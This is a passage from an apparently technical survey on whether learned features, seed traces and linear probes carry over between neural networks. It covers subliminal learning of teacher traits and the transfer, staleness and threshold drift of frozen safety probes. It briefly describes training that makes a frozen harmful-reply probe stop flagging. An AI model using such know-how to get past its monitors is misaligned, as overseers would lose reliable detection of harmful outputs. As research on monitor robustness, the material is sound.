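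Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a dictionary learns the most common features first and adds rarer ones as it grows. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, only a few of which are active for any input. Under some further conditions, they prove that a dictionary of size m recovers a feature with frequency p if

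p ≥ C · T(m)

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common and C is a constant. A larger m makes T(m) smaller, so a feature that meets the condition at one size also meets it at every larger size. The features at risk of being missed are the rare ones.

For each of two models that turn text into vectors for search and similar tasks, Peng and colleagues compared the dictionaries of features that autoencoders learned. In dictionaries of 4,096 features, about 70% of the directions had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The principal components of the same data, which are the directions of greatest variance, mostly shared none. This is good evidence that common features are more than accidents of the autoencoder. But the study only compared dictionaries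 for the same model, so it didn't test whether two models have the same basic features.

Feature stability also depends on the kind of autoencoder. On GPT-2, autoencoders that penalise the total activation had almost no unstable features, while those that keep a fixed number of features active had about 5% to 12%. The more stable kind reconstructed the activations less accurately. An "unstable" feature may therefore reflect the researcher's choice of autoencoder more than anything in the network.

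### Features in different language models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared the features that sparse autoencoders found in different language models, such as Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B. For each comparison, they ran both models on the same text and paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They discarded pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common among their top tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. In most comparisons, 10% to 30% of the pairs remained, but only 7% did between Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B.

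They then tested whether the remaining features were arranged similarly in the two Gemma 2 models. A middle layer from each model gave an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. SVCCA ignores differences that an invertible linear map could remove. The distances between features had a correlation of only 0.195, though this was still far above the value of about 0.0004 for random pairs. The shared features therefore seem to be related by something close to a linear map, but not by a pure rotation. A probe with a fitted linear map could still work under these conditions, but one that uses anchor coordinates would probably do worse.

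The 10% to 30% is not an estimate of how many features two models share, because the filters also remove genuine matches, such as two features that both respond to commas. Some features will also be missing because the autoencoders differ, for the reasons that Paulo and Belrose identified. If two autoencoders trained on the same model share only 30% to 42% of their features, then differences between models can't fully explain why two models share only 20%. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train several autoencoders on each model and compare the overlap within models to the overlap between them.

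Lan and colleagues had to run both models on the same text to find the pairs of shared features, so a readout that uses those features is an assisted readout.

### Recurring dimensions in 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, avoided training an autoencoder on each network's activations. They showed 22,248 photographs of objects to 162 vision models and recorded how similar each model found every pair of photographs. They then approximated each model's similarity table S as

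S ≈ WWᵀ

where W has one row per photograph and 50 columns, and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension that groups certain photographs together, such as animals or red things. Since every model saw the same photographs, its columns can be compared directly with those of any other model.

Mahner and colleagues matched each dimension to its counterpart in each of the other 161 models and averaged the similarities, correcting for chance by shuffling the photographs. The universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions recurred imperfectly. Most models had both widely shared and idiosyncratic dimensions.

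Network size did not explain which dimensions were universal, nor did accuracy, architecture, training objective or training data. This counts against the idea that larger or better vision models converge on a common set of dimensions, at least in the layer studied, just before the output. A dimension's meaning was a much better guide to whether it was universal. Human raters could find no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. About 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped objects wholly or partly by concept. A readout designer can therefore be more confident that a new network will represent a common kind of object than a subtle visual property. The study does not show where in the activations to find that representation, because its similarity tables stay the same when the activations are rotated.

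The idiosyncratic dimensions contributed as much to a model's similarity table as the universal ones did, so differences between networks can be a substantial part of how they represent the world. Differences between autoencoders trained on the same network may be mostly detail, since unstable autoencoder features had little effect on GPT-2.

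## What a shared starting point leaves in trained networks

Two networks with the same initial weights begin with the same coordinates, so a frozen probe might still work on both after training. How likely this is depends partly on whether the shared weights were random or came from a trained model.

By the reordering argument, training can erase the seed's influence on a network's outputs but not on its coordinates.

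### Agreement between outputs

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how similar the outputs become. They used PolyPythia, a collection of small language models trained repeatedly with different seeds, and took five seeds at each of its five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 4,662 positions in English text, they computed the KL divergence between two models' next-token predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical. They then averaged it over positions and pairs of seeds.

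Agreement went through four phases:

1. Until about step 16, the models give every token nearly the same probability, and agreement hardly changes.
2. From step 16 to 256, agreement rises sharply as the models learn how common each token is.
3. From step 256 to about 2,000, it falls sharply as they begin to use context, each in its own way.
4. After that it slowly recovers. The recovery begins at about the time the models become able to continue patterns they have seen earlier in a text.

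Larger models recovered faster. The smallest barely recovered at all and ended training about as far apart as they had started.

The models' predictions improved throughout, even in the third phase. Two models can both get closer to the data while moving further from each other if they make different errors. Suppose that in some context the next word is "mat" 70% of the time and "sofa", "roof" or "moon" 10% of the time each. Two untrained models that give each word 25% make identical predictions, and their KL divergence from the data is 0.45. After some training, both give "mat" 60%, but one gives "sofa" 30% and the other gives "roof" 30%, with 5% for each remaining word. Their divergence from the data has fallen to 0.14, while their divergence from each other has risen from 0 to 0.45.

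The recovery was also uneven. Models agreed well on common tokens and function words such as "the", but they ended training further apart on rare tokens than they started. Bangachev and colleagues found a similar dependence on word frequency in representations.

Agreement on test questions recovers less. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared multiple-choice answers across seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On two science tests, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. They also found sudden jumps in training loss in two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4. Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3, which may have made their largest models look less alike than models of that size normally are.

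Some evidence suggests that the outputs of independently trained networks become more similar as the networks get larger, at least among small models. This is only weak evidence about their internal activations, because a small KL divergence between two networks' outputs does not guarantee even a linear map between their representations.

### Traces of the seed

Longer training also makes seeds harder to detect. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three models with 1 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, varying only the seed. Each model then continued the openings of web pages, and a classifier was trained to identify which model had written a text. The classifier was right 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When the models saw the data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights, its accuracy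 was 39.9%.

These traces are faint. By comparison, the same kind of classifier reached 85.0% accuracy on models from six different families, where guessing gives 16.7%. A classifier that only counted word fragments did almost as well on the three seeds (44.5%), so the seed mostly affects how often a model uses particular words. The classifier's accuracy declined when Suzuki and colleagues extended training to 1 trillion tokens, whether the models differed in data order or initial weights.

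A more specialised test may still identify the seed. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random sequences of tokens to untrained transformers. One model with 1.2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens predicted one particular token as the next token for 10.2% of the sequences. With another seed, the model preferred a different token. Li and colleagues trace these preferences to the activations, which contract toward a direction that depends on the initial weights. They report that the preferences persist through training and can be used to distinguish models that differ only in their initial weights.

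The seed can also survive in the weights themselves. Pythia's embedding matrix, which holds one vector per token, has some rows that no token uses. The training data never affects these rows, and weight decay only shrinks them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared these rows at the first and last steps of three training runs and found cosine similarities above 0.999999997. Anyone with the initial weights could use the rows to identify the run.

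Neither trace helps a probe much. The spare rows carry no information about the input. Any reliable difference between seeds is enough for a fingerprint, but a frozen probe for harmful requests works only if one particular concept keeps its direction.

All this evidence comes from models that are small by current standards. PolyPythia has ten runs at each size up to 410 million parameters, and the runs by Suzuki and colleagues reach 1 billion. Madaan and colleagues had trained ten models with the Llama-2-7B design on 210 billion tokens each, the largest controlled set that van der Wal and colleagues knew of in early 2025, but the checkpoints were not public. We can therefore only extrapolate about whether the seed has less influence on much larger models.

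### Subliminal learning and the case for shared initial weights

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs that seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect. In their main experiment, a teacher told to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers then also prefers owls. The effect failed when teacher and student had different starting points, which suggested that they must share their initial weights.

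The theoretical reason is easiest to see for small changes. Let the teacher's weights be θ + Δ, where θ are the shared starting weights and Δ is the change that gave the teacher its trait. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by a small multiple of JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that step with Δ is

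Δ·(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So imitating the teacher on any inputs, even meaningless ones, never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer. This isn't guaranteed for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that, in two language models, the teacher's instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, and that training the student on the teacher's numbers installs a closely aligned vector in it. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the trait. They then took steering vectors for the same traits from two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo. Steering usually helped a model predict its own trait-biased numbers, but steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's. They conclude that subliminal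 learning fails between models because models represent concepts differently.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the link between animals and numbers is essentially random noise in the weights. When they added the same random noise to teacher and student, the student's gain in preference rose by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model. On their account, teacher and student must share initial weights because otherwise their noise would differ. They also found that students of instructed teachers did not acquire a steering vector, which conflicts with the account by Blank and colleagues.

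In these experiments, "the same initialization" usually means the same fully trained model, with the same initial weights, data and data order. The experiments therefore cannot show which of these three matters.

### The October 2026 test

Tang and colleagues separated these factors. They gave teacher models a preference for an animal, had them generate number sequences, and trained each student on 10,000 of the sequences. They measured the probability that the student would complete sentences such as "My favorite animal species is the" with the teacher's animal. They trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference.

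A run counted as successful if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. To estimate how many runs would succeed by chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled which students counted as controls. Every condition had significantly more successes than chance would produce. In the table, the gain is the increase over the matching control student, in percentage points, and the median covers successful runs only.

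| Shared by teacher and student | Successful runs, Pythia-160M | Median gain | Successful runs, OLMo-1B | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

For Pythia, "data" means the order of the training texts, since all the models used the same ones. For OLMo, it means the collection of texts.

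Subliminal learning thus does not require shared initial weights. They do help in Pythia-160M, where they raise the median gain from 0.8 to 6.0 points when the data order differs. But keeping the initial weights and changing only the data order lowers the gain from 35.3 to 6.0 points, which removes most of the same-model advantage.

In OLMo-1B, shared initial weights gave no advantage when the data differed (2.1 points against 2.5). The comparison with the smaller models doesn't show whether size weakens the effect of shared initial weights, because using different texts is a bigger change than reordering the same ones, and the two model families also differ in design and training.

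The success criterion is better for showing that transfer exists than for measuring its typical strength. A gain of less than one point can count as a success, and the medians leave out all the failures. Individual runs also vary widely, and one student in the Pythia group with nothing shared gained 61.1 points.

Besides the similarity of the two models, the size of a gain depends on how well the teacher can pass on a preference and how well the student can acquire one. Tang and colleagues tested checkpoints from different points in training and found that these two abilities develop separately. Numbers from the Pythia-160M checkpoint at step 85,000 affected later checkpoints more than they affected that checkpoint itself. Weak transfer can therefore mean that the student is poor at acquiring preferences, even if its internals closely match the teacher's.

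### Number frequencies and coordinates

A preference can also spread through the frequencies of the numbers. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's sequences, then built artificial sequences by drawing every number independently with those frequencies. The artificial sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia-160M, and 5% to 36% in four OLMo-1B models. If two models associate a number with dogs for similar reasons, such as patterns in their training text, the number can transmit a preference for dogs without any correspondence between the models' units.

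In another version of the experiment, the student was trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities for text the student wrote. Preferences transferred in all four conditions, with no consistent advantage for identical models. Much of the transfer came through the probabilities of animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed the names from the training signal, almost nothing transferred from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, although some transfer remained between identical models.

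Even perfect subliminal learning would not show that two networks share coordinates. Reordering a student's units before training should not make the preference any harder to acquire, but it would make a frozen probe fail. Preferences also pass in both directions between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which cannot share coordinates because their widths differ.

The advantage of shared initial weights in Pythia-160M shows that some network-specific links between numbers and animals persist when the data order changes. It is therefore plausible that some coordinates persist too, but testing this directly would require applying a frozen probe across two networks with the same initial weights and different data orders.

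### The flaw in PolyPythia

Tang and colleagues planned to separate the effects of initial weights and data order using three PolyPythia models with 160 million parameters, called the "weight-seed" models. These were supposed to have the same data order as the original Pythia-160M but different initial weights. The weights did differ at step 0, as independent random draws should, but at step 1 they were identical to the original's. Something had reset them, and the spare embedding rows confirm that the finished models were trained from the reset weights.

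The reset apparently did not clear Adam's running statistics, which still contained a gradient from the discarded weights. The first real update therefore differed from the original's, with a cosine similarity of 0.67. By the end of training, the weight-seed models were about as far from the original Pythia-160M in weight space as models trained on the data in a different order.

Any study that uses the weight-seed models to isolate the effect of initial weights is therefore comparing runs that started from the same weights, and the similarity it finds may come from that shared start. Results from PolyPythia's ordinary seeds, which change both initial weights and data order, don't have this problem. Tang and colleagues checked three of the ordinary 160-million-parameter runs and found that their initial weights differed. Fehlauer and colleagues used the ordinary seeds, so their results are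 unaffected. The rotation tests by McCann and by de Varda and colleagues are also unaffected if they used the ordinary seeds.

The "data only" row for Pythia in the table comes from two replacement models that Tang and colleagues trained with new initial weights. They also retrained Pythia-160M with the original initial weights, data order and software version, but on 8 graphics processors instead of 32. With fewer processors, numbers are added in a different order, which causes tiny rounding differences. Subliminal transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between models trained with different data orders.

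A designer who finds a concept's coordinates in a trial run may not be able to reuse them just by repeating the run with the same seed. The final run may also need the same hardware configuration, and the coordinates would no longer carry over if the designer deliberately changed the data.

### Probes on a model's descendants

A fine-tuned or distilled successor inherits its base model's trained weights, in which the concepts already have directions, and its further training is usually much shorter than the original. A frozen probe is therefore much more likely to transfer from the base model to its successor than between two networks that share only random initial weights.

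*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* measured how far the direction from safe to unsafe prompts turns in such successors. The four base models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. Distillation turned the direction by 30° to 35°, and instruction tuning, which makes a base model into a chat assistant, turned it by 17° to 34°. The AUROC of the unchanged probes barely changed on the distilled models and changed by −0.006 to +0.027 on the instruction-tuned models. On a second set of prompts, which the probes had not been trained on, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053 across both kinds of successor.

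If safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds, the cosine rule for preset directions applies here too. A probe that is 35° off would keep 82% of the separation between the clouds, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to 0.85.

The probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation on the distilled models, even more than this rule predicts, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's score. The angle didn't predict how much AUROC would change. Directions for properties unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by similar amounts, so the rotation seems to be a general effect of distillation.

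### When a frozen probe goes stale

Results are less favourable for a wider range of probes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, applied frozen probes for four properties at six layers of two chat models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, after routine updates. Some updates were quantizations, which store the weights with fewer bits. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources by training a small add-on to the weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

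| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes losing at least 0.05 | Probes ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

How much a probe loses after an update depends as much on the property it detects as on the update. Across all updates, 57.1% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 35.9% for harmful requests and 7.9% for requests that a model should refuse. The personal-information probes were weaker to begin with, and some updates trained the models to rewrite text containing personal information.

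This helps explain why distillation seemed so harmless. Duan's refusal probes used XSTest, the same prompt set as the distillation study, and were the most stable of the four kinds. The distillation study also picked the layers where safe and unsafe prompts were easiest to separate, while Duan included less suitable layers. A probe's success on one descendant is therefore weak evidence that a different probe will work, even on the same model.

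Fine-tuning usually moves the information a probe reads rather than destroying it. In 42 cases that Duan checked, a new probe on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. In a separate test, a map between the old and new activations, fitted on unlabelled prompts, repaired all 111 stale probes, though recovering as little as half of the loss counted as a repair. Both remedies require fitting something to the updated model, so the result is an assisted readout rather than a frozen probe.

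Training can do more damage when it targets the probe itself. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned a model to lower a probe's score. The frozen probe eventually stopped flagging harmful replies, although harmful and harmless replies remained separable. Repeatedly refitted probes rotated by up to about 90° from the original.

### Thresholds

A probe can also keep its AUROC but become unusable as an alarm. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the threshold of each harmful-prompt probe so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the probes to updated versions of the models, in 18 comparisons across 16 public updates. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01%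 to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a constant spread, a shift of only 1.3 standard deviations is enough to raise the false alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. In practice the spread also changes, and Shire and Kim needed both changes to account for the false alarms.

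A developer who has kept some harmless prompts can easily correct the false-alarm rate by running them through the updated model and choosing a new threshold. This required no new labels and brought the rate back to within about 4% of its target on average.

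## Carrying a probe between independently trained language models

Developers replace their models often, and each replacement usually requires new labelled data for every probe. Recent experiments tested whether an old probe can be reused on a model with a separate training history. The hardest version applies the probe to the new model without any adaptation. Easier versions allow unlabelled anchors, a map fitted on unlabelled text, or new labels.

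### Raw probes

Bakker and Louizos could test raw probes on only one pair of models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, because most of their models differ in width. These two come from different companies, but both have 32 layers with 4,096 units each. Bakker and Louizos fitted linear probes about 80% of the way through one model and applied them unchanged at the same depth in the other.

The probes used multiple-choice questions with two or four options, taken from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), SciQ (science) and MMLU (here, general knowledge). Some probes predicted which option the model would choose, and others predicted which option was correct. Raw probes averaged an AUROC of 0.966 when tested on the model they came from. When transferred between Llama and Mistral, they averaged 0.480, about what we would expect from the symmetry argument.

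The individual scores ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, which is wider than expected. A random direction at this width should score about 0.48 or 0.52 if the inputs form clouds that spread equally in every direction. The range is probably wider because a few directions hold much of the variance in real activations. A misaligned probe's output depends mostly on those directions, which may happen to correlate with the answer, positively or negatively.

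Raw probes for unsafe replies averaged 0.497 between the same two models. In a third test, where each model had to judge whether its own reply was safe, they averaged 0.639. The 0.639 average might reflect a slight agreement between the models' coordinates, but the test can't rule out luck because the repeated runs changed only the data and the probes, leaving a single pair of networks.

### Anchored probes

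With anchors, the coordinates of the two models no longer have to match. For k anchors a₁, …, aₖ, the new coordinates of an input x are its angles to them:

r(x) = (θ(x, a₁), …, θ(x, aₖ))

θ(x, a) = arccos [ g(x)·g(a) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖) ]

Here g(x) is the model's activation vector for x. Bakker and Louizos join the activations of all layers into one long vector, so they don't have to match layers across models. For Llama-3.1-8B, g(x) has 131,072 entries, but r(x) has only k. In every model, the third entry of r(x) is the angle to the third anchor.

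They carry a probe from a source model to a target model as follows:

1. Draw 300 anchors at random from the training examples (600 for the safety probes) and run both models on them. This step needs no labels.
2. Compute r(x) for labelled examples in the source model. Standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then fit a linear probe.
3. Freeze the probe together with those means and standard deviations.
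4. Compute r(x) for new inputs in the target model and apply the frozen probe.

On the trivia tasks where raw probes averaged 0.480 between Llama and Mistral, anchored probes averaged 0.940.

The main experiments on trivia and safety used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For prompts from the BeaverTails and Toxic-chat collections, the safety probes predicted whether the Llama Guard classifier would rate the model's reply unsafe. A separate group of four models solved mathematics problems, and the probes predicted from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether its final answer would be correct.

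When Bakker and Louizos had several source models, they tested each one's probe on the other source models, using those models' labels, and carried the best one over to the target. They used no labels from the target. The table gives AUROC for the target's own anchored probe and for the carried probe. The last column is the share of the own probe's above-chance performance that the carried probe keeps, (carried − 0.5) / (own − 0.5).

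| Prediction | Own probe | Carried probe | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option the model will choose | 0.998 | 0.994 | 99.1% |
| Correct option | 0.937 | 0.896 | 90.7% |
| Unsafe reply | 0.912 | 0.850 | 85.0% |
| Correct solution in mathematics | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88.1% |

The losses are larger when false alarms have to be rare. At a threshold that flags 10% of safe replies, the target's own probe catches 82.0% of unsafe BeaverTails replies and a carried probe catches 63.5%. On Toxic-chat, the figures are 65.9% and 53.0%. About one in ten Toxic-chat replies is unsafe, so among 1,000 replies each probe would raise about 90 false alarms, and the target's own probe would catch about 66 of the 100 unsafe replies while the carried probe would catch about 53.

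These figures also assume a threshold set for the target. Bakker and Louizos measured the catch rate at exactly 10% false alarms on the target's own replies, so they did not test whether the source's threshold carries over. Thresholds often fail even when the same model is updated, and there is little reason to expect them to work better between unrelated models.

### Probes that may read the model's answer

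The best results come from tasks in which the model answers with a single letter and the probe reads the activations immediately before it. By then, any model that follows the instructions must have selected A or B and must represent the choice in a form its last layers can use. It is therefore unsurprising that a probe predicting the model's choice transfers almost perfectly.

Predicting the correct option looks like a harder test, but a probe can do well at it by reading the model's choice, provided the model usually chooses correctly. If a probe's score revealed only whether the model was going to choose A or B, and each was correct equally often, the probe's AUROC would equal the model's accuracy. A score that also reflected confidence would usually do better. The carried probes fit this pattern fairly well on the two-option questions:

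| Questions | Average accuracy of the models | Own probe | Carried probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 68.8% | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| MMLU | 87.4% | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| SciQ | 95.8% | 0.994 | 0.993 |

On TruthfulQA, a model's own probe is right far more often than the model, so it clearly uses something beyond the model's choice. Much of that extra signal does not transfer to other models or from other questions. An anchored probe fitted on SciQ scores 0.740 on TruthfulQA within the same model and 0.745 in a different model, so changing the model does not lower the score when the questions are already unfamiliar. Both results make sense if most of what transfers is a general signal, such as the option the model is about to choose.

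Changes to the prompt provide some further support. Stripping the prompt to the question and its options lowered the AUROC of anchored probes on their own model by 0.081 on average, but changed that of carried probes by only 0.011. Bakker and Louizos tentatively suggest that a model's own probe relies partly on brittle features that a carried probe cannot use.

A direct test would score carried probes only on questions that the target model gets wrong. A probe that reads the model's choice should score below 0.5 on those questions, while one that reads which answer is true should not.

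The other two tasks don't depend on an answer letter, but they have other shortcuts. Llama Guard assigns the safety labels from the text of the prompt and reply alone, so a safety probe needs only a representation of what the text says. In mathematics, the probe may partly be detecting the difficulty of the problem, which is largely the same for every model. The transfer is no less useful for monitoring, but it is better evidence that models represent text similarly than that they represent their own reasoning similarly.

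### A small model's probe on a large model

Bakker and Louizos also carried probes between three Llama models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted the correct option on two-option MMLU questions from all subjects. The table's rows show the source models and its columns show the targets.

| Source | 1B target | 8B target | 70B target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
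| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

A probe from the 1B model does almost as well on the 70B model as the 70B model's own probe. This suggests that a developer could save compute by building a probe on a small model and using it on a large one. A probe from the 70B model does no better than guessing on the 1B model.

The 0.948 is not evidence about independently trained models, because these models are not independent. Meta, which develops Llama, says it made the 1B model by pruning the 8B model and then trained it partly to imitate the outputs of the 8B and 70B models. Bakker and Louizos describe the three only as members of the same family.

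However, the relationship between the models doesn't explain the pattern. Transfer fails when the 1B model is the target, even though it is just as closely related to the larger models. Probes can also transfer as well between unrelated models. On the two-option general-knowledge questions from MMLU, probes from the six smaller models scored 0.976 on GPT-OSS-20B and 0.979 on Gemma-3-12B, about the same as those two models' own probes.

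The 1B probe scores 0.682 on its own model and 0.948 on the 70B model. Similarity between the models can't explain this improvement by itself, since the probe would score 0.682 again on a perfect copy of the 1B model. The probe must pick out something that predicts the right answer better in the 70B model. The option the model is about to choose would fit, because a stronger model chooses correctly more often. If the 1B model is often close to guessing, its choice is a poor predictor of the right answer, and a probe that reads that choice does poorly on the 1B model, whichever model it was trained on.

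Across the six models and six versions of the trivia questions, carried probes predicted the correct option better when the target model was more accurate (rank correlation 0.976). Part of this correlation arises because some question sets are harder than others, but the six models' accuracies and transfer scores also came in the same order within two-option TruthfulQA. Llama-3.2-3B was last in both. It answered 55.8% of the questions correctly, and carried probes averaged 0.464 on it, although its own probe worked well. Meta made this model from Llama-3.1-8B, in the same way as the 1B, but even a probe from that parent did not transfer.

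Model size seems to have little effect on transfer. For the safety probes, transfer averaged 0.814 both between models of similar size and between the 3–4B and 7–8B models. Pairs from the same family did only slightly better than other pairs, at 0.849 against 0.808.

### Failures on competent models

Transfer can fail even when the target model is good at the task. Transferred probes for correct mathematical solutions scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than guessing, while an anchored probe fitted on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.787. The angles to the anchors contained the information, but they had to be combined differently than in the other models.

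GPT-OSS is the only target in this test with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the network's parts. Bakker and Louizos mention this as a possible cause but can't separate it from other differences. GPT-OSS also reasons before it answers, so its first 128 tokens may be a different kind of text from the source models' worked solutions. Trivia probes transferred to GPT-OSS very well, so the cause does not affect all tasks.

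Safety probes had mixed results on models from new families. On Toxic-chat, carried probes scored 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B, 0.726 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 on GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS's own probe scored only 0.731, so the carried probe was just 0.062 worse. Scores on BeaverTails were even lower, but they are imprecise because only 1.0% to 4.8% of these models' replies were unsafe.

Some failures depend on which model the probe was trained on. Mistral's BeaverTails probe scored 0.429 on Llama-3.1-8B, worse than guessing, and did badly on most other models too. Yet Llama's probe scored 0.829 on Mistral. The geometric relationship between the two models is the same in both directions, so a single similarity score for the pair could not have predicted this difference.

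Changing the data can lower a probe's score more than changing the model. On Toxic-chat, anchored probes scored 0.875 when fitted on the same model's Toxic-chat replies. When fitted on BeaverTails, they scored 0.702 on the same model and 0.651 on a different one. Probes fitted on one set of mathematics problems scored 0.705 when carried to both a new model and an easier set, GSM8K. Raw probes carried to GSM8K on the same model scored only 0.630.

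### Two rules for moving a direction

A researcher can run both models on a large unlabelled corpus and fit maps between their activations instead of using anchors. Probes and steering vectors need different maps, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*.

Let h_A and h_B be the activations of models A and B on the same text. One regression predicts B from A, and a second predicts A from B:

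h_B ≈ M h_A + c

h_A ≈ N h_B + e

If the models have different widths, M has no inverse, so N needs its own regression.

Adding a steering vector δ to h_A changes the predicted h_B from M h_A + c to M h_A + Mδ + c. The constant c cancels, so the corresponding shift in B is Mδ.

To get a probe's score w·h_A from B's activations, the researcher replaces h_A with its prediction from B:

w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B + e) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·e

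The probe for B is therefore Nᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map applied to w. The constant w·e matters only for the threshold.

The rules give different results when B is a copy of A with the second axis stretched by a factor of three. Adding (1, 1) to the activations in A then corresponds to adding (1, 3) in B. In A, a probe with weights (1, 1) gives the activation (2, 1) a score of 3. That activation becomes (2, 3) in B, so the probe's weights must be (1, 1/3) to keep the score at 3. Applying the forward map to the probe would instead give weights of (1, 3) and a score of 11, mostly from the second unit.

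If B is a rotated copy of A, the two rules agree, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose. The rules differ only to the extent that distances within A differ from distances within B.

### Results with fitted maps

Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at one layer of each model. They fitted the maps on 12,800 sentences and half-sentences from Wikipedia. The concepts were truthfulness, sentiment in restaurant and shop reviews, and "unknown". A factual question counted as "unknown" if the model gave no correct answer in six attempts.

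For steering, they used the difference between a model's average activations with and without the concept. They compared steering vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that a vector couldn't have a larger effect just by disturbing the model more. The table shows the above-chance AUROC of a transferred probe, or the steering effect of a transferred vector, as a share of what the target model's own probe or vector achieved. The ranges cover the six combinations of source and target.

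| Concept | Probe performance kept | Steering effect kept |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 81–91% | 44–69% |
| Sentiment | 86–91% | 65–93% |
| "Unknown" | 89–96% | 30–79% |

For truthfulness and sentiment, the probe kept a larger share than the steering vector in 11 of 12 cases. But the evidence for a real difference is weaker than this count suggests. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker defined strong transfer as a share of at least 80% and weak transfer as a share below 50%. Only one case showed strong transfer for the probe and weak transfer for steering. Two showed strong transfer for both, and the other nine were inconclusive. The 12 cases also involve only three models, so one unusual model would affect many of them.

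AUROC also overstates how well the carried probes work. The targets' own probes already scored 0.96 to 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, where even a large loss of separation lowers AUROC only a little. The carried probes kept 65% to 79% of the separation between the two groups of inputs, measured in standard deviations. By this measure, they beat steering in 9 of 12 cases. Converting from AUROC to separation would also lower the 85.0% for Bakker and Louizos's safety probes to about 77%.

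Part of the steering loss may come from the maps. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts used to test truthfulness and sentiment. The probes still kept more than 80% of their performance, which is possible because a probe only needs the map to be accurate along the direction it reads. A steering vector also depends on how the target model's later layers respond to the shift, which the map was not fitted to predict.

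In some cases, probes transferred well only with the correct rule. When the researchers used the forward map to move probes into Gemma, they kept between −10% and 17% of their performance, where a negative share means an AUROC below 0.5. With the correct rule, the probes kept 86% to 91%.

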